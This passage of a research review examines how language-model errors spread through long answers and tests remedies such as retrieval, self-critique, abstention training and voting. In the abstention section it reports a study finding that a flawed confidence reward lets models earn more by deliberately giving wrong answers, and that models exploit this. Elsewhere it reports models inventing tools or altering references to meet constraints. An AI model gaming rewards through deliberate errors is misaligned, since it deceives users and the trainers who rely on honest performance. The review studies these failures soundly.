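$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The $\lambda$ term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from this average, and the $\nu$ term keeps the average unchanged. The intervention therefore reduces risk without reducing bias.

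It lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent across six models from three families. For Qwen3 8B, the share fell from 34.6 to 12.8 per cent. Increasing the risk did not help the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, which supports the idea that the variation matters.

This is an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, because the oracle has to run alongside the model. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. The intervention acted throughout the answer, so it could have both prevented new errors and stopped old ones from spreading.

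A narrower version of the intervention acted only between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second claims. But the test included only answers that already had a second unsupported claim, and some of those claims would have changed if the model had simply written them again without the intervention. For Qwen3 8B, the intervention prevented 33 to 39 per cent. In that model's ordinary answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, half of the claims that followed an unsupported one were supported. This comparison is rough because the selected answers may have been harder. Rerunning the model without the intervention would have been a better control.

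### A detector that responds less to later errors

Semantic entropy is a standard way to detect hallucinations. It samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Chakrabarti adapted it to individual claims by checking whether each of 25 other answers supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

The score was 28 to 34 per cent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in the run. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). A detector that works well on the first error may therefore miss many of the errors after it.

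Chakrabarti attributes the lower scores to the model's renewed confidence after the first error, but they could also result from how the score is calculated. If the model invents a designer for the shop's lights and then invents the designer's home town, the other 25 answers probably won't mention the town. All 25 would then count as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. A detail can therefore score low because it is obscure, even if the model would not repeat it.

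### Whether larger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti's paper opens with the claim that bigger language models are less reliable. This claim is based on the relative increase in the share of unsupported claims between the start and the end of an answer. The next table shows the LongFact++ results for Qwen3. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's estimates.

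| Model size | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 2.2 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 3.1 |

Unsupported claims become more frequent as an answer goes on, and the relative increase is much steeper for the 32B model than for the 0.6B model. But the 32B model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model makes at the start. The larger model is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants fewer falsehoods, whatever the length of the answer.

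The relative rise also has a ceiling that depends on the starting point. A model that starts out wrong 63 per cent of the time can rise by at most 59 per cent, because it would then be wrong every time. The paper's figure of a 39-fold growth in degradation comes from another set of prompts, where Qwen3 1.7B started at 90.1 per cent unsupported and rose by 5.8 per cent, out of a possible 11 per cent. The 32B model started at 13.8 per cent and rose by 229.6 per cent.

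Odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. On LongFact++, the increase in odds grows with model size from 0.6B to 4B parameters but shows no steady trend after that. The larger models get worse faster than the smallest one, but this is weaker than the headline claim.

If errors become more frequent over the course of an answer, that doesn't prove that they spread. Writers often put the best-known facts first, and a model that does the same will reach less familiar material later. A large model may then start well and decline even if its early errors don't cause the later ones.

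Comparing neighbouring claims is a more direct way to check whether errors spread. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 0.6B made an unsupported claim 74 per cent of the time after a supported one and 80 per cent after an unsupported one. For the 8B model, the figures were 29 and 50 per cent. An error predicts another error more strongly in the larger model, although that model is wrong less often. Difficult facts may occur close together, so this comparison can't show that the first error caused the second.

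### Changing the earlier text

Experiments can distinguish between these explanations by changing the earlier text while keeping the task the same. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, using a task in which models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G). The right answer for each letter doesn't depend on earlier answers, but a model was less likely to get the next letter right when the researchers put mistakes into its earlier output. Correcting earlier mistakes improved accuracy, but by less than adding mistakes reduced it.

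Longer output also reduced accuracy, but nearly all of this effect appeared within the first 67 letters. The DNA experiment shows that errors can spread without any faulty inference, since no letter is a premise for another. When a text already contains mistakes, the model seems to continue the pattern by making more.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are less affected by earlier errors. The models kept a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. The researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history at different rates and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

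With a correct history, larger models did better, and those above 200B parameters were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell in models that answered directly, even the largest. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training to reach correct results may make a model less likely to continue the pattern. The reasoning models were also given only their earlier answers, not the reasoning behind them, which may have helped.

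Errors can also carry over in conversations with leading models. *HalluHard* (2026) recorded how often incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared in later ones. GPT-5 gave 299 incorrect references and repeated 5 per cent of them, while the newer GPT-5.2 gave 166 and repeated 20 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 but rose to 9 per cent for GPT-5.

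### Planting errors in a chain of thought

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to 100 school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish. For each problem, each model saw two versions of these steps, one correct and one with a planted mistake. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

| Model | Correct steps | Planted arithmetic error | Change (points) |
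|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | −29 |
| Mistral Large (675B) | 97% | 89% | −8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | −3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |

In one problem, the planted step gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and gave 27 instead of 28. The halving was correct, so the wrong answer came entirely from the planted error. In another problem, a step read 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, used 33 and got the right total.

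Size mattered much less for other changes. Removing steps lowered the 3B model's score by 15 points but had almost no effect on the large models, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered no model's score by more than 6 points. The arithmetic errors were unusually easy to correct, because each problem contained all the numbers needed to redo the sum.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited reasoning models' chains of thought on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model in the study could already solve. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers then had each model continue from the edited text eight times and checked whether most of its answers were right.

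The models nearly always recovered. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5B parameters) recovered least often. Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. After the invented fact, for example, a 14B model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an edit modestly improved recovery in most cases.

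Rewording the reasoning without changing its content caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. For most models, the reasoning also became much shorter. A model may therefore have less chance to correct itself when its chain of thought sounds more confident.

Recovery also made the 1.5B model's reasoning longer. The increase averaged 66 per cent after an invented fact, and an irrelevant paragraph made the reasoning more than seven times as long.

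Another test swapped the models after the edit. The 1.5B model succeeded on 65.3 per cent of problems when it continued its own edited reasoning, while QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1 per cent when it continued the same reasoning. The reverse swap hardly helped the small model, which succeeded on 67.1 per cent when it continued QwQ-32B's text. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it.

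### Why the results differ

Chakrabarti's headline result compares relative increases, while the planted-error experiments measure how many final answers are right. A larger model can have a greater relative increase and still give more right answers, because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

The studies also differed in whether the models used reasoning. Chakrabarti ran every model without its reasoning mode and excluded reasoning chains from the study, while Von Recum and colleagues tested only reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues provide the best link between the two. They found that reasoning protected Qwen3 models, a family Chakrabarti also used, against the spread of errors. Reasoning would therefore likely reduce the spread of errors in long factual answers too, but the running-total task doesn't test that directly.

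Finally, a model can correct an error only if it has something to check it against. The arithmetic problems supply the numbers, and von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models could solve. A model writing about an obscure person may have no correct fact to return to, as with nearly all of Sadi and colleagues' questions, and then writing "wait" doesn't help it correct the error.

Whether a model can check an early causal claim depends on the information it has. Suppose it first credits a shop's new lights for a rise in December sales. If it has the sales sheet, it can look at earlier Decembers and change its answer. If the owner mentions only the lights and the increase, the model has no figures to check, and each further sentence about how lighting affects customers makes the first claim look better supported than it is.

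## What retrieval, abstention and self-checking do for reasoning

Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, to give the model something to check its claims against. Developers also ask models to criticise their own answers, train them to abstain when they are unsure, or take the most common of several answers. All these methods can reduce the number of false answers. But an explanation can go wrong in its premises or in the inference from them, and a method may fix only one of these, or only the form of the answer.

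### Retrieval

Suppose a retrieval system gives the shop owner's model two articles about how lighting affects customers. The model has true premises about lighting, but neither article shows that the new lights raised this shop's sales. The shop's sales figures for earlier Decembers would help more, but a search for articles about lighting won't find them.

*SoK* (2026), a review of systems that plan their own searches, reports that models still hallucinate when the retrieved passages are on topic but don't contain enough information. It cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33 per cent. *From Association to Causation* (2026) describes CausalRAG, a system that matches a question to a graph of causes and effects and summarises the causal paths it finds in the documents. Such a path shows that a document claims a causal link, but the document may be wrong. *Causal-Counterfactual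 RAG* (2025) adds that retrieval systems rarely test causal claims by asking what would have happened otherwise.

Advani measured whether retrieval improves the reasoning itself. The study repeated its step-by-step scoring with helpful reference text added to the questions. It reports the results as effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of scores:

| Task | Effect of retrieval |
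|---|---|
| Questions combining several facts | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| School science | About 0 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.93 means the average answer with retrieval scores higher than 82 per cent of answers without it. For an effect of 0.23, the figure is 59 per cent.

Retrieval helped most where the answer depended on facts a small model might lack, which suggests that it mainly corrected premises. Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. With retrieval, the share of calculation errors, which here include misapplied facts, fell from 60.3 to 52.7 per cent, while the share of invalid inferences rose from 14.3 to 17.6 per cent. These are shares of the flawed steps, so the rise doesn't mean that retrieval made inference worse. The number of invalid inferences would have stayed the same if retrieval had reduced the number of flawed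 steps by 19 per cent.

The reference text was ideal, so ordinary searches would probably help less. If the judges asked whether the supplied context supported each step, the scoring may also have favoured retrieval, because a step can pass that test more easily when relevant context is supplied.

Pandey (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Even with a passage containing the answer, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong. It also incorrectly answered 41.6 per cent of the questions it had previously got right.

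However, many of these passages may not have been evidence for the answer. Pandey searched about 2 per cent of Wikipedia for any passage containing the words of the answer, and found one for 75.6 per cent of the questions. If the answer is "Paris", a passage can contain that word and have nothing to do with the question. The experiment therefore shows that extra text can distract a small model, but we can learn less from it about how well the model uses good evidence.

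*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model with retrieval on questions from the same two datasets. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 27.7 to 50.1 per cent on one and from 24.6 to 43.8 per cent on the other. Across four datasets, its false answers fell from 61.4 to 46.5 per cent of all questions. Llama 3.1 8B also gave more correct answers with retrieval, but its false answers rose slightly, from 53.1 to 54.1 per cent, because it abstained less often. Retrieved text can make a model more likely to answer even when the text doesn't settle the question.

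### Self-critique

Self-critique adds no new facts, so it can help only if the model can find its own mistakes. In Advani's experiment it often lowered the reasoning scores, with effects of −0.14 to −0.33. An effect of −0.33 means the average answer after self-critique scores higher than only 37 per cent of the answers without it. The average effect over all models and tasks was −0.14, so that range must leave out cases where self-critique did little or helped. Telling the models to verify each step as they went had a similar average effect, −0.15.

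Advani suggests that small models write text that reads like a critique without detecting the errors, and add false justifications. The study didn't test this, but it fits how models learn the form of an explanation from their training data.

Even when self-critique raises accuracy, the reasoning may not have improved. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) had models answer questions, review their answers and revise them. A program extracted the final answers and counted any it couldn't read as wrong. If a model ran out of space before stating its answer, then stated the correct one after the review, its accuracy rose even though it hadn't replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The researchers separated these cases from those where both answers were readable. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

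| Model size | Total change in accuracy (points) | From changed answers | From readability to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| 2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| 4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| 9B | +14.5 | +0.8 | +13.7 |

Nearly all of the gain from self-critique came from repaired formatting, and the two smallest models made their readable answers slightly worse. A reader who saw only the totals would miss this and conclude that self-critique helps larger models more.

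Some real corrections could be hidden among the answers that the program couldn't read at first. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had already written and forced them to finish with a valid option letter. The 9B model's gain then fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, so formatting explains most of the gain but perhaps not all. The exception was short factual questions, on which the 4B and 9B models made small but real improvements. The study had only one model of each size, so differences in training could also explain the contrast between small and large models.

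Self-critique works better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested it on logical formulas, where the model must choose which variables are true so that the formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model changed 12.75 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong. Across the types of problem in a larger reasoning benchmark, the gains were bigger where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65), although the ratings of how easy they were to verify came from language models.

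It is less clear whether stronger models are better at correcting themselves. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors on arithmetic problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7 per cent. But the DeepSeek model got 94 per cent of the 500 problems right, so it made about 30 errors and corrected about five. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

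A model cannot check the claim that the new lights raised sales the way it could check a logical formula. It can check whether its explanation contradicts the sales sheet, but checking the sheet cannot rule out every other cause.

### Training a model to abstain

Abstention training adds a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward, like the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Under the rule in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model should answer when its confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty in points. The threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 point and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

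Wei and colleagues trained two small models with a penalty of 1 point. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that, like most benchmarks, treated abstentions as wrong answers and so gave the models no reason to abstain. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, without retrieval.

| Model | Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
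| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstention counts as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstention costs nothing | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstention counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstention costs nothing | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training for accuracy alone produced more correct answers and more false ones. Abstention training cut Llama's false answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by only about 1 point. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4 points. Neither model gave more correct answers than before, so they mainly improved at deciding when to answer.

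Learning when to abstain on one set of questions doesn't always carry over to others. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left Qwen3 14B unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge which of the original's answers to release. On questions similar to the training set, this selector released more answers than a filter based on the original model's own confidence (30.9 per cent against 20.2), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5 per cent against 23.0). On a second set of factual questions, it scored worse than a system that never answers. Training the answering model itself, on a small budget, produced no consistent gain.

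Another approach trains a model to state its confidence, so that users can decide which answers to trust. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent confident. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a badly designed reward can encourage deliberate errors. One of their reward schemes pays

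$$1 - k(1-c)^2 \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -kc^2 \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $k$ sets how much calibration matters. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right and says so. Its expected reward is $0.3 - k \times 0.3 \times 0.7$. With $k = 2$, this is −0.12, but a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about 0. The model does better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong. With $k = 1$, the honest attempt earns 0.09, so the incentive disappears. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit such flawed rewards on practical datasets too.

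### Confidence in a false cause

An abstention rule depends on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. If a model is 95 per cent confident that the new lights raised sales, it will answer under a 90 per cent threshold even if the claim is false. Good overall calibration doesn't prevent such errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence, 900 about simple facts and 100 about causes. If 846 of the factual answers and 54 of the causal ones are right, the model is right 90 per cent of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, even though 46 of its 100 causal answers are wrong.

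Checking whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. As Terven and colleagues note, methods that look for disagreement between answers can miss consistent errors. A model strongly biased towards inferring causes may name the lights as the cause every time.

These experiments also rewarded only the final answers to factual questions, so a right answer with a bad reason would earn the full reward. The questions had known answers, but nobody could answer the owner's question if told only about the lights and the increase. Recognising this requires the model to judge the evidence, which it may not learn from practice in recognising when it has forgotten a fact.

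### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several chains of thought and selects the most common final answer. It helps when different attempts go wrong in different ways. If a model has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each time, the majority of five answers is right 68 per cent of the time. But if the chance is 40 per cent, voting lowers it to 32 per cent. Voting therefore reinforces the answer the model already favours, even when that answer is wrong.

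Majority voting can reduce hallucination without any training. Wei and colleagues found that as they sampled more answers from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, the majority answer was more often correct or an abstention and less often false. After training for accuracy alone, the model almost never abstained and most of this benefit disappeared.

Mehta (January 2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy. Mehta gave four models 100 school arithmetic problems and, like Lanham and colleagues, compared their answers with and without reasoning. A chain of thought counted as faithful if the two answers differed. The table shows the results for 1, 5 and 20 samples.

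| Model | Accuracy | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 90% → 86% | 54% → 51% → 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% → 74.3% → 74.3% | 27% → 89% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 99% → 98% | 44% → 48% → 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% → 86% → 83% | 26% → 21% → 22% |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's improvement with five samples. The most striking result is Claude's rise in faithfulness from 27 to 89 per cent. Mehta attributes it to "overthinking", in which the model second-guesses initially correct answers.

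That explanation doesn't work, because the model generates each chain without access to the others. The test also scores each chain individually, so the vote can't affect the result. Taking more samples should only give a more precise estimate of the same percentage. The jump therefore suggests a problem with the measurements, as does the accuracy of 74.3 per cent, which is impossible on exactly 100 problems.

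The test covers only causal faithfulness. Voting counts only the final answers, so it doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound or gives the model's real reasons. If three reasoning chains arrive at "Christmas" for three different bad reasons, they still outvote two that arrive at "the lights".

### Reasoning training and invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that another approach, training models to reason better, can increase hallucination. They studied models that can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. They gave the models requests that required a particular tool, but provided either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The model should have said that it couldn't help, and the researchers counted how often it instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

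They then trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning to use tools, with and without a reasoning step before each action. The last column shows the model's average reward on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
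| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training on arithmetic problems that involved no tools also made the model invent more tools. Its general ability to follow instructions fell only slightly after the tool training, so a broad decline in that ability doesn't explain the increase.

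Yin and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the reasoning step. The two training runs used the same data and rewards, which supports this. But the model trained with reasoning also improved much more on the tool tasks, so it may have invented more tools partly because it had more thoroughly learned the habit of using tools.

Preference training taught the model to admit when the right tool was missing instead of inventing one, and to use the right tool when it was available. This reduced calls to invented tools but also erased about half of the gain in task reward. The paper calls such a loss unavoidable, although it tested only two remedies on one model.

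Results from newer models are less alarming. With no tools, turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B raised the rate from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent, or about four more requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose more clearly, from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent.

### Facts under strict constraints

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) studied how reasoning affects models' answers when a request is hard to satisfy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to name ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where many of the best-known papers appear at conferences rather than in journals. The models had no search tools, had to fill in every detail and could not answer "I don't know".

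With little or no reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and named real conference papers. With reasoning, they obeyed it more often, but sometimes by changing the facts. One model attributed a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up the issue number and pages. The table shows the share of each kind of reference. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others, and some of those references may have errors in their details.

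| Kind of reference | GPT-5.2, reasoning off → on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper that breaks the restriction | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% → 65.2% | 21.2% → 49.2% |

Niimi concludes that reasoning models sacrifice truth to follow the request. The last row shows that they also found far more references that met the request. The effect on accuracy differed by model. The share of references with every detail correct rose from 56 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 63 to 49 per cent for Gemini.

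Altered references are harder to catch than invented ones, because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper. Similarly, if the shop owner insists on a single cause for the increase, the model might adjust a detail to fit the explanation, although Niimi's experiment didn't test causal claims.

### Fewer falsehoods and better reasoning

Most of these studies measured either false answers or reasoning quality, but not both. The table shows to what extent a lower hallucination rate came with better reasoning for each method.

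| Method | Effect on false statements | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Fewer in one small model, about the same in another | Higher step scores with ideal text, probably through better premises; no test of causal inference |
| Self-critique | Little real change in most models from 4B to 12B, and often harm below that | Lower step scores at 7B to 8B; more right answers from larger models on easily checked problems |
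| Abstention training | Far fewer in two small models | Not measured, because the reward depends only on the final answer |
| Majority voting | Fewer in one untrained 8B model | No sound evidence of improvement |
| Reasoning training | Many more invented tool calls in a 7B model | Better results on arithmetic and tool tasks |
| Reasoning under strict constraints | More altered and invented references | Better at meeting the request; mixed effect on accuracy |

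## Training small models to show what each causal step rests on

Most of those methods reward or select final answers, and few teach a model what a well-supported explanation contains. Researchers have also tried to teach this directly by fine-tuning small models on explanations that state their grounds. The simplest approach uses longer explanations. Others have the model write a graph of causes and effects, or cite the earlier steps that support each new one.

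### Long explanations in the model's own words

Zhao and Yan wanted to correct small models' tendency to see a causal link between almost any two events in a news story. The existing datasets give only a yes or no for each pair of events, so they built a pipeline that produces explanations as well:

1. A 235B reasoning model writes two worked examples, one about a linked pair and one about an unlinked pair.
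2. Llama 3.1 8B sees these examples and writes similar explanations for other pairs. The pipeline keeps only those that end in the right answer.
3. The target model, the small one that will receive the training, rewrites each explanation in its own words. If its version ends in the wrong answer, the pipeline keeps the original.
4. The target model trains on the resulting explanations.

They chose this design by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on explanations of different lengths and comparing the resulting causal hallucination rates (CHR). CHR is the gap between the model's accuracy on linked pairs and its accuracy on unlinked pairs.

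| Training explanations | Average length (tokens) | CHR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.55 |
| Short, by Qwen2.5 7B | 242 | 59.79 |
| Longer, by Llama 3.1 8B | 317 | 34.68 |
| Longest, by Llama 3.1 8B with the worked examples | 482 | 30.60 |
| Longest, rewritten by the target model | – | 24.42 |

Earlier work, mainly on mathematics, had suggested that small models learn poorly from long explanations. The longer explanations here also interpreted more of the passage and contained more steps, and Zhao and Yan think this added content explains why their result differed.

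They also conclude that rewriting helps only if it doesn't raise perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The evidence is weak. For the middle-length explanations, one rewriting prompt raised perplexity from 2.35 to 2.36 and CHR from 34.68 to 42.81. Another lowered perplexity to 2.34 and CHR to 33.77. A perplexity difference of 0.01 or 0.02 seems too small to explain such a large change in CHR.

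CHR measures only bias, so the mean accuracy in the main experiment also matters. The last two columns of the table follow from CHR and mean accuracy.

| Model | Training | CHR | Mean accuracy | Linked pairs right | Unlinked pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 83.54 | 52.97% | 95% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Explanations as first written | 23.39 | 56.51% | 68% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rewritten explanations | 6.26 | 66.00% | 69% | 63% |
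| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 76.43 | 55.58% | 94% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Explanations as first written | 17.13 | 55.51% | 64% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rewritten explanations | 9.14 | 63.44% | 68% | 59% |

(For Qwen without rewriting, the paper's text gives a CHR of 30.39 instead of 23.39. The mean accuracy is not in dispute.)

The full pipeline nearly removed Qwen's bias. The difference between its yes rates for linked and unlinked pairs also rose from 6 to 32 percentage points, though its ability to tell them apart is still modest. Linked pairs are rare in this test, so only about 29 per cent of its yes answers would be correct after training, up from 19 per cent. It also missed 31 per cent of the real links, up from 5 per cent.

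Without rewriting, Llama's CHR fell by 59 points but its mean accuracy stayed the same, so it had only exchanged one kind of error for another. Qwen's mean accuracy was about the same whether it was trained on yes-or-no labels alone (56.74 per cent) or on explanations it hadn't rewritten. In both models, most or all of the gain in discrimination came with the rewriting.

These scores cover only the verdicts, not the explanations. The pipeline also accepts any explanation that ends in the right answer, so some training examples may reach that answer through unsound reasoning.

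### A graph of causes and effects

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of points joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In a causal DAG, each point is a variable, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the shop, one arrow might run from Christmas to the new lights and another from Christmas to sales. The owner wants to know whether a third arrow should run from the lights to sales.

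A graph is useful because it shows which comparisons are fair. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the graph has arrows from age to both the drug and recovery, so the effect of the drug has to be calculated within age groups:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_{a} P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}, a)\,P(a)$$

Here $do(\text{drug})$ means giving everyone the drug, rather than looking only at people who happened to take it, and $a$ stands for the age group. Half of the patients were young, so the formula gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 per cent with the drug and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent without it. The raw recovery rates, 60 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without it, had made the drug look helpful.

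In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write such a graph in words, reason from it and then answer, a method they call CDCR-SFT. The training data came from CLADDER, a set of causal questions with known graphs. DeepSeek-R1 received each question with its graph, described the causes and arrows, and wrote reasoning that used them. The researchers kept 6,357 examples whose answers matched the key, and made about four times as many by shuffling the order of the causes and arrows.

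They tested the method on four models with 7B or 8B parameters. CLADDER contains questions about what tends to occur together, what an intervention would change and what would have happened otherwise. WIQA contains questions about how a change would affect a process described in a text. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false or unverifiable text. For two of the models, the table compares the full method with the best of five prompting methods and with training on questions and answers alone.

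| Model | Test | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLADDER | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIQA | 52.4% | 49.1% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluEval | 51.7% | 45.0% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | CLADDER | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | WIQA | 41.5% | 38.7% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B | HaluEval | 46.9% | 49.1% | 51.7% |

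On CLADDER, Llama slightly exceeded the human score of 94.8 per cent. The other gains were much smaller. On WIQA, Llama got only seven more answers right out of 212. HaluEval pairs each false text with a true one, so guessing would get about half right, and the trained models did little better than that. The paper's abstract mentions a 10 per cent improvement in hallucination, but Llama beat the best prompting method by only 3.2 points. It beat majority voting by about 11 points, but majority voting had done worse than guessing.

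Training on answers alone removed both the graph and the written reasoning, so the experiment shows only that the two together help. Ordinary step-by-step explanations might have helped as much as graphs.

The graphs also improved, with GPT-4o mini's average rating of Llama's rising from 8.49 to 9.56 out of 10. But a better graph next to a right answer doesn't prove that the model used the graph. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests this by editing a structure that a model has written, such as a checklist, so that it implies a different decision, much as Lanham and colleagues tested chains of thought. For CDCR-SFT, a researcher could delete the arrow from the drug to recovery and see whether the model still reports an effect.

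### Steps that cite earlier steps

Lu and colleagues built DAGVUL after finding that 30.3 per cent of correct verdicts on software faults came with the wrong cause. DAGVUL also produces a graph, but an arrow from Step 1 to Step 3 means that Step 3 rests on Step 1, whether or not either step describes a cause.

Each explanation starts with facts copied from the code. Every later step has to cite the steps it depends on by number and name the kind of analysis it applies. The last step either confirms a fault or explains why the code is safe. A simple explanation might run:

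- Step 1: The program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a name.
- Step 2: It copies up to 64 bytes from the user into that memory.
- Step 3 (from Steps 1 and 2): The copy can run past the end of the reserved memory.
- Conclusion (from Step 3): The code is vulnerable.

The model first trained on 8,157 graphs written by DeepSeek-R1, after a program had removed steps that led nowhere. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

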